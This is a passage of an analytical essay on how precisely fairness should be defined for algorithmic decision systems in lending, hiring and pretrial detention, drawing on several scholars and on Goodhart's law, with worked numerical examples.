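Stating a definition precisely, publicly and in advance constrains the designer, but tailoring it to the problem gives the designer another choice to make. A legislature could hold designers to account with one exact rule for every system, which would leave them less discretion than tailored definitions do. But such a rule would suit some problems badly, as equalized odds does for insurance premiums, and would be impossible to meet in others.

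So the mission-creep argument supports precise public commitments, but it doesn't show that they should differ from problem to problem. That requires the separate argument that different decisions cause different harms. Specificity might still help accountability indirectly, because officials would probably grant exceptions to a universal rule that produced absurd results, and designers could exploit those exceptions.

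People can also dispute what a universal rule covers. New York City required all employers to use the same measure, the impact ratio, so they could not choose a more favorable one, but they could still decide that the law did not cover their software.

### "Fair enough" AI

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, argue that the law is also unfair to designers. They imagine a court system choosing software to predict which defendants would endanger the public if released before trial. Three products remain:

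- Option A is fairly accurate overall, but more often overstates the risk for Black defendants and for men.
- Option B makes errors equally often across races and genders, but makes slightly more of them for everyone.
- Option C is as accurate as A and as even-handed as B, but uses more sensitive personal data.

Official guidance doesn't tell the court which to choose. Bambauer and Zarsky say that lawmakers promise accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias without ranking these goals and then criticise systems that fall short on any one of them. Critics can therefore use the large number of measures to attack almost any system, just as designers can use it to defend almost any change.

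Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of the study behind the Upstart dispute, which compared loan offers for three fictional applicants who differed only in whether they had attended Howard University, New Mexico State University or New York University (NYU). The study's finding was the first example of a discriminatory algorithm in the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that a student at the 25th percentile of NYU's entering class scored about 200 points higher on the SAT admission test than one at the 75th percentile of Howard's.

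They ask whether the charge of bias would stand if Howard graduates got the same rates as graduates of the University of Idaho, a mostly white university with similar entrants. They also ask whether it matters if Black borrowers default less often than white borrowers on the same terms. The *Blueprint* answers neither question, so a lender could not have used it to learn in advance what to avoid.

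Bambauer and Zarsky expect lawmakers to keep avoiding these choices, because sacrificing any popular value makes someone angry. Where the law sets no priority, they would accept almost any "conscientious and well-considered" trade-off as fair enough. However, they would not excuse a flaw that a designer could fix without significantly worsening another kind of fairness. A, B and C could all pass this test, but a tool as error-prone as B and as biased as A would fail. They also want companies to document the reasons for their design choices. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) similarly recommends that developers choose the criteria that suit their use and be open about the trade-offs.

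The rule against needless flaws is valuable, and an auditor who knew the alternatives could apply it. But the rest of the test leaves designers almost as free as a broad definition does. A company could replace A with B and later return to A, writing a thoughtful memo each time. The designer who sold ankle monitors could have written carefully about false positive rates without mentioning its sales. Bambauer and Zarsky mostly leave aside the procedures that would make such decisions reliable, so they don't assign anyone to review and reject such memos.

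Others want outsiders to set the limits. A 2023 report by the research institute AI Now recommended bright-line rules because companies can comply with procedural requirements superficially. Bambauer and Zarsky reply that the worth of such rules depends on which values come first and on how AI compares with human decision-makers, and that the public has not agreed on either for most uses.

Critics should not punish a designer for breaking a priority that nobody had set. But public disagreement is a weak reason to let the designer decide. If the court picks Option C, defendants give up the data, and if it picks Option A, some defendants stay in jail because the tool overstated their risk. The company that built the tool faces neither consequence. For a minor decision, letting the designer choose may still be better than waiting years for a law.

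### Who should choose?

Each possible decision-maker has a different weakness.

| Who chooses | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Knows the system and can decide before launch | Gains from a definition that is easy to meet |
| Agency | Can compare many designers' systems | May lack expertise, and its priorities can change with the government |
| Legislature | Has the authority to settle disputes about values | Tends to avoid explicit trade-offs |
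| Court | Is independent and hears the facts of a case | Usually acts only after someone sues |
| Affected people | Know what the errors cost them | Disagree, and may need help with the measures |

Several parties can also share the choice of definition. Meta and the Justice Department negotiated the limits on housing advertisements, and a judge could enforce them. The people who might see the advertisements had no formal part in this, although they had the most to lose from a weak definition.

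### Asking the people affected

Researchers have tried several ways to find out which definitions ordinary people would choose. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues interviewed four parents and eight social-work students, five of whom had worked as social workers. The interviews were about software like the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. In video calls of about 90 minutes, participants examined artificial cases based on the county's data. They judged three possible fairness rules for each of five characteristics, including the child's age and the family's race.

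Of the 60 answers about each rule, 40 supported equalized odds, 26 supported demographic parity, and 25 supported ignoring the characteristic altogether. But sometimes the only way to achieve equalized odds is to make the system less accurate for one group, which participants generally opposed. They also understood the questions differently, so two people with the same opinion could give opposite answers. Some thought they were being asked whether a fair system must satisfy a rule, others whether satisfying it would be enough, and others whether the rule should be mandatory.

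Participants disagreed about individual cases too. Cheng and colleagues showed them 14 pairs of cases and asked which one in each pair, if either, the system should prioritise. Participants were unanimous on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. Interviews with 12 people cannot establish what the public thinks, and the researchers found the parents through social media and parents' groups, not through the child welfare system.

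A much larger survey suggests that some preferences depend on the decision and others don't. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, recruited 777 Americans and gave each participant one of four scenarios. Some had to choose between less bias and more accuracy, and also between less bias and preventing employees from estimating how many women were in the system's training data.

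| | Prison sentences | Hiring | Mortgages | Medical insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred accuracy to less bias | 80% | 68% | 75% | 78% |
| Preferred less bias to privacy | 73% | 67% | 43% | 44% |

The answers about privacy differed significantly between scenarios, but the answers about accuracy did not. The private information was the same in every scenario, so the type of decision probably caused the difference. These results support tailoring the balance between bias and privacy, but give less reason to tailor the balance between bias and accuracy.

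The survey's wording may have affected the answers about accuracy. Bosri and colleagues described bias as favouring brunettes, partly to discourage people from saying what they thought they should. Some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalising one, and they might have answered differently about race. The survey's completely unbiased system also gave "highly incorrect" results, whereas Option B in the court example makes only slightly more errors than A. The survey therefore doesn't show that most people would choose A over B.

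People may also want stricter limits than designers do. In *I think this is fair*, 26 people without AI expertise set their own limits for a credit-scoring system. Those who chose equalized odds to protect foreign workers accepted an average gap of 3.2 percent, while experts commonly accept 10 or 20 percent. But strict limits had no downside in the task, such as more bad loans. The survey answers about accuracy suggest that people might accept larger gaps if they did.

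Demographic parity gets little support in these studies, and nobody in the credit-scoring study chose it. In a survey about a medical tool, *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) estimated how much weight people gave to three kinds of fairness. For race, they gave 0.14 out of 1 to equal predictions (demographic parity) and 0.44 to equal errors, measured against surgeons' decisions. Yet New York's impact ratio and Meta's variance both resemble demographic parity. One reason may be that regulators can check demographic parity without knowing who would have done the job well or rented the flat.

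Asking people to choose from a list also gives power to whoever writes the list. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people write their own criteria for a credit-rating system, with help from software and researchers. Their criteria covered procedure as well as outcomes. They could specify, for example, that a person's gender must not contribute to the result. A designer who had asked the same people only about error rates would have missed their concerns about procedure.

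### Limiting the designer's choice

One reply to this objection is that designers should have to justify their definitions. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, argue that publishing every measure isn't enough, because someone must still decide which ones matter most. They draw a comparison with greenwashing, in which a company discloses only the environmental figures that make it look good. They propose that designers first ask what purpose fairness serves in the decision, use the answer to decide which idea of fairness suits it, and then choose a measure that captures that idea.

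The invented lender might start from the principle that good borrowers should not lose out because it neglected their area. Measuring new and existing customers separately doesn't capture this, since neglect is the reason so many of Group B's good borrowers are new. A critic could object to separating them on that ground without disputing any figures. The division would make sense if the lender started instead from the principle that it should treat people alike when it knows equally little about them. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's method exposes the reasoning to criticism, but the designer can still ignore the critics.

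A justification constrains the lender more if someone else must approve it. A regulator could ask to see the overall gap of 8 points before agreeing to two definitions. The regulator must be able to refuse, because advice is easy to overrule, as Amsterdam's welfare recipients found. Wu and colleagues' advice about incentives might work better in reverse, with designers having less say the more they gain from an easy definition. Approval does give discretion to the regulator, which may be careless or too close to the industry, but the lender would have to persuade a body that doesn't share its profits.

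Regulators could also set a common minimum that no tailored definition may remove. For example, they could require every lender to report its approval rates and, where it can estimate them, its error rates for all applicants together. This would reveal the 8-point gap however the lender divided its customers. A reporting requirement is easier to apply everywhere than a common limit, because differences in base rates can make a limit impossible to meet but don't prevent reporting. Regulators could also include the rule against needless flaws in this minimum.

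Regulators could also standardise how designers choose a fairness measure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* mentions decision diagrams that researchers have made to help practitioners choose. If a regulator adopted one, a lender that wanted to use a different measure from its competitors would have to explain why its problem was different.

Finally, designers could be required to publish a reason for every revision, so that outsiders could compare it with earlier reasons. If the lender first treated new customers as a separate group because it knew little about them, and later gave a different reason for doing so, critics could ask why the reason had changed.

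Even with these safeguards, someone still has to decide where one problem ends and another begins, and which errors matter most. Tailoring gives that person more to decide than a universal rule would. The objection therefore holds when a designer writes its own definition, especially if it has already tested its system in private. It is weaker when the designer must commit to a definition before any results exist and another body can reject it. The lender could still propose treating new customers separately, but it would have to do so before knowing whether this would help it pass.

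## Do precise definitions miss the harms that matter most?

An outside body can stop a designer from writing a convenient definition of unfairness, but even an honest definition may leave out the worst harm a system does. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that this usually happens. He is a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and calls the work "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". In his view, an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. He considers it a category error to ask whether the software alone is fair, because fairness belongs to the whole process that produces a decision, including the organisation and its staff.

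### Harms without a disparity

Narayanan notes that if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still be using it to help decide which defendants to jail before trial, partly because of crimes they might commit. Some legal scholars consider this unjust whatever the defendant's race, because it fails to treat people as responsible for their own choices. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Narayanan does not take a side on detention here, but he thinks the focus on disparities has led people to neglect these questions.

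He cites a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detaining someone, and that no existing tool could identify anyone who posed that much risk. Their study is as quantitative as any fairness audit, but it measures how much detention harms anyone rather than how one group fares compared with another.

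Narayanan also discusses hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, which scores applicants from videos, found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face greatly raised the score.

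Fairness measures can miss this kind of failure completely. Suppose a program ignores all information about applicants and picks 30 percent of them at random. On average, it selects the same share of every group and wrongly rejects 70 percent of the suitable applicants in each. It satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, and its expected impact ratio under New York City's formula is 1.00.

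Narayanan thinks such software does harm even if it treats every race and sex alike, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work. Employers mostly use it to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build it. A fairness measure compares only the people one system assesses, so it cannot show that applicants for better-paid jobs rarely face that system. A definition tailored to a single decision has the same limitation.

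### Between the score and the outcome

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) had already called it a "category error" to treat fairness as a property of software. They describe five traps for designers. In the framing trap, a designer guarantees something about the software's output, but the outcome also depends on how people use that output. Judges, for example, usually receive a risk score as advice and may follow it in some cases but not others.

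Narayanan gives the example of Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after the state introduced a risk assessment tool. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends releasing 60 of every 100 defendants of each race. Rural judges follow all of these recommendations, urban judges follow half, and neither group releases anyone else.

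| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release, rural courts | 48 | 12 |
| Recommended for release, urban courts | 12 | 48 |
| Released | 48 + 6 = 54 | 12 + 24 = 36 |

The tool satisfies demographic parity exactly, and no judge treats the races differently, yet the racial gap in release rates is 18 percentage points. A definition based on releases instead of recommendations would capture this gap. But the company that built the tool cannot control the judges, so the definition would have to bind the court system as well.

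Narayanan calls such a combination of software, rules and officials an "algorithmic bureaucracy", and wants researchers to study how it sets goals, turns them into policies and decides individual cases. Precise rules can fail badly in individual cases. In one of Narayanan's examples, a Facebook content moderator could not persuade her manager to remove a photograph whose caption implied that a white family's Black child was a pet. Apparently, no rule covered a meaning that came from the picture and caption together. Officials usually have some discretion so they can handle cases nobody foresaw.

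When software decides and nobody has discretion over the outcome, people need a way to appeal. Narayanan considers the lack of appeals and explanations a root cause of many algorithmic injustices, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. He finds that companies and governments are more willing to fix a statistical disparity than to provide appeals, because appeals require staff and organisations often buy the software to save on staff.

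In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom gave another reason why setting goals is difficult. He argued that officials cannot rank values in the abstract, and that they learn how much safety they would give up for liberty only by choosing between actual policies. If he was right, a court that must fix its error costs and tolerance in advance may not yet know what it wants. But software needs explicit goals, so Narayanan asks for a process that makes those goals clear to the public and reflects a compromise between the people with a stake in them. This process might take place while analysts build and evaluate the model. Narayanan's proposal supports publishing a definition but conflicts with fixing it before anyone sees results. A court could do some of both by comparing draft models on old cases, settling the definition, and then testing the chosen model on new cases.

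### Formal and substantive fairness

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green (2022) takes the objection further by considering a risk assessment tool that makes no mistakes. At the reoffending rates in ProPublica's data, the tool would label 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants higher risk. It would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. But if courts jailed everyone with that label, they would jail Black defendants more often, partly because of social conditions that past and present discrimination created. Green calls the usual approach to fairness "formal" because it examines one decision in isolation.

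Demographic parity would register the 12-point gap, but the court could not tell from that measure what to do about it. If the court offered high-risk defendants housing and treatment instead of jail, the same gap would mean that Black defendants received more help, and its moral meaning would be close to the opposite. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) makes a related point about two algorithms that provoke different moral intuitions even though both have error rates that differ by race.

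Green's alternative, "substantive" fairness, draws on theories of equality that aim to end social hierarchies. It has three steps:

1. Ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. If so, look for reforms that reduce the differences before the decision, such as better schools and housing, or that reduce the harm the decision does.
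3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms.

For pretrial detention, reducing the harm could mean detaining fewer people at any level of risk. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending. He also suggests using software to help people clear old criminal records or claim welfare. He recommends relying on the usual fairness measures only if both answers in the first step are "no".

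Green presents this as a way around the theorems about conflicting measures, since equal base rates would remove the conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that when people change their behaviour in response to a system, satisfying the conflicting measures together requires different rewards or penalties for members of different groups who receive the same classification. That is a problem for anyone who would equalise reoffending by adjusting penalties group by group, but less of one for Green's proposals on housing and schools, which work outside the classification.

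A more serious difficulty is that people disagree about the answers to Green's questions. He admits this, and complains that supporters of formal fairness tend to answer "no" to both questions in the first step, even for pretrial detention. "Reduce social hierarchy" is also such a broad aim that a designer could use it to justify many changes. Green would give disadvantaged communities a significant say in the answers, which reduces that danger if those communities have real power over the designer.

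Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, would replace fairness with "algorithmic reparation", which aims at repair and redress. Wu and colleagues share some of this aim, since they describe algorithmic fairness as fundamentally about correcting injustice. But they want adjustments to be small and tied to a documented history, and they think this caution helps keep the public's trust.

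### Portability and formalism

Another trap that Selbst and colleagues describe, the portability trap, is a reason to tailor definitions to the problem. Programmers value reusable code, so they treat predicting reoffending, loan defaults and job performance as the same kind of task, and some have built a "fair wrapper" meant to fit around any classifier. But a definition assumes things about the people and institutions around it, and these assumptions may be false elsewhere, even in another court in the same country. Selbst and colleagues warn that labelling code "fair" encourages others to use it where it is unsuitable.

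Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is partly about procedure, depends on context and remains open to political dispute, and that a formula loses all three features. They call this the formalism trap, and it counts against precise definitions. For example, firing a worker may be lawful for one reason and unlawful for another, although the outcome is the same. They add that because people's ideas of discrimination change, writing one of them into software takes a side in an unsettled dispute and makes that choice hard to change.

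These warnings are compatible if a definition can be specific without being a formula. A court could promise every defendant the reasons for a high score and time to contest it before a judge. That promise suits pretrial hearings in particular and involves no statistics. Selbst and colleagues, who do not reject mathematics, recommend that designers first ask whether a technical solution is appropriate, keep their value judgements visible and state the limits of what they build.

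### Goodhart's law

Even a measure that suits the problem may stop working once someone's success depends on it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. People usually quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an employer that hires a quarter of the people it interviews. A new law then requires women's interview rate to be at least 80 percent of men's.

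| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 40 | 40 |
| Women interviewed | 24 | 32 |
| Ratio of interview rates | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Men hired | 10 | 10 |
| Women hired | 6 | 6 |
| Ratio of hiring rates | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The employer complied with the law by interviewing eight more women, whom it had no intention of seriously considering. This wasted the women's afternoon, and the interview ratio was no longer a good guide to the hiring ratio.

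The damage done by pursuing a measure instead of the goal depends on how far the two can differ. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, systems that score 10 points above average on the measure will typically be 5 points above average on the goal. Pursuing the measure is then inefficient but still useful. If very large discrepancies are common enough compared with large improvements in the goal, the highest scores come mostly from the discrepancy, and among those top scorers a higher score can go with a worse result on the goal.

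A published threshold is therefore risky when a designer can improve the measure more easily than reduce the harm. Adding interviews, for example, is easier than changing whom a manager hires. A pass mark of 0.8 increases the risk, because one more interview can move an employer from 0.79 to a pass, and an employer who has already passed gains nothing from improving further. The risk is smaller if the measure is close to the harm, as the hiring ratio is, and if outsiders can collect the data themselves.

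Keeping the threshold secret would not help much. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game, but notes that people cannot properly understand a system without knowing its metrics. Secrecy may stop the people being assessed from gaming the system, but it cannot stop the designers, who know their own target. Selbst and colleagues point out that COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that asked, for example, how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, and a defendant could easily guess the safe answer. That is a reason to keep some details of the scoring secret, but not the limit on unfairness.

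*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) recommends setting several requirements, each backed by verifiable records, so that a good fairness score cannot make up for poor oversight. This would make the requirements harder to game. But if they include several fairness measures, differences in base rates between groups may make it impossible to meet them all.

### Can a better definition answer the objection?

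A designer could respond to much of this by writing a fuller definition. For example, an employer could require its software to predict job performance better than chance by a stated margin, which the random program would fail. It could also promise a written reason for every rejection and a human review within 30 days. Finer statistics can help too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so the biases cancel and the selection rates look equal. To detect this, the thesis trains a second model to guess people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the second model guesses better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently. The test is strict, because a lender that used income the same way for everyone could fail it if the groups' incomes differed.

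Goodhart's law also applies to promises about procedure, because an employer can keep such a promise without serving its purpose. If it promises human review, it can keep that promise with a reviewer who spends a second on each appeal. The employer could add the share of appeals that succeed to its promise, but it could then raise that share by making appeals so difficult that only the most obvious mistakes reach a reviewer.

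Some harms are also hard to include in a definition for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes complaints that compare a person's treatment with other people's from complaints that do not, and notes that some scholars would not call the second kind "fairness". A designer can still write them down under another name. But if the complaint is that courts should not jail people on the basis of predictions, a clause in the tool's definition of unfairness cannot answer it, because accepting the complaint would mean not using the tool for that purpose.

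Supporters of precise definitions can also reply that critics can see what a stated limit leaves out. Researchers were able to find the gaps in Meta's targets because the targets were public. However, those researchers already knew a lot about advertising, and most readers of a definition will notice only what it contains. Selbst and colleagues describe "rhetorical closure", in which people redefine a problem so that they can declare it solved. Narayanan thinks hiring vendors have benefited from this, getting good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products work. A definition would be harder to misuse if it listed its known omissions. For example, an employer might have to state next to its impact ratio that it has not tested whether the score predicts job performance.

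Broad definitions also miss harms. An employer that promises only to be "fair" has no more reason to test its software's accuracy than one that publishes a ratio, and it gives outsiders less to examine. This answers the objection well when the designer interprets the broad definition, but less well when a judge or regulator does, because they can use it to recognise a harm that nobody had listed. For example, a worker who complained that an employer's extra interviews were a sham would lose under the 80 percent rule but might win under a ban on unfair hiring.

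### A broad duty to look, a narrow licence to adjust

The mission-creep argument is about changes that designers make in the name of fairness. Looking for harm doesn't change the system, so a designer could have a broad duty to look for it. The designer would have to study appeals, complaints, accuracy and what happens to people after a decision, and publish what it found. But it could adjust the system for fairness only under its published definition. Before adjusting the system to address a new kind of harm, it would have to persuade an outside body to amend that definition.

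Suppose the invented lender, whose definition covers only refusals, discovers that its approved borrowers in Group B pay two percentage points more interest than equally reliable borrowers in Group A. Under a broad definition, it could immediately change its interest rates however it liked and call the change fair. Under the combined arrangement, it would publish the gap and propose a second measure. The designer who sold ankle monitors would also have had to report the gap in selection rates, but could not have lowered the cut-off on their own authority.

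If 5,000 borrowers in Group B each owe $10,000 and are charged an extra two percentage points of annual interest, a six-month wait costs them about $500,000 in total. In the meantime, the outside body could order refunds, or suspend a system that was doing serious harm. Suspension could also cause harm, because the people who take over the decisions may be biased too.

A broad search will also produce false alarms, because some gaps will appear by chance. This is another reason to separate looking from adjusting, so that the designer can check a finding on new data before anyone acts on it. A harder problem is that "look for harm" is a vague standard, so a designer that does not want to find anything can search badly, especially if its findings could help people sue it. The outside body would need to specify minimum searches and have the power to order others.

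None of these authors proposes combining a general search for harm with narrow measures. Wu and colleagues ask designers to justify each adjustment for the specific problem, but they don't require a general search. Green comes closest to requiring one, because he asks broad questions before allowing narrow measures, but he wants the answers to lead to broad reforms. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to a smaller issue, combining a duty to examine data for bias with a narrow permission to use sensitive data for that purpose.

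Narayanan would probably accept the duty but object to part of the licence. He and his co-authors hold that fairness measures are at best diagnostics that may alert people to discrimination in the wider system, and that designers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. To meet this objection, the licence could make a breach of the limit a reason to investigate, with the outside body deciding on the remedy. The designer would then gain less by manipulating the number, but the penalty for a breach would no longer be predictable.
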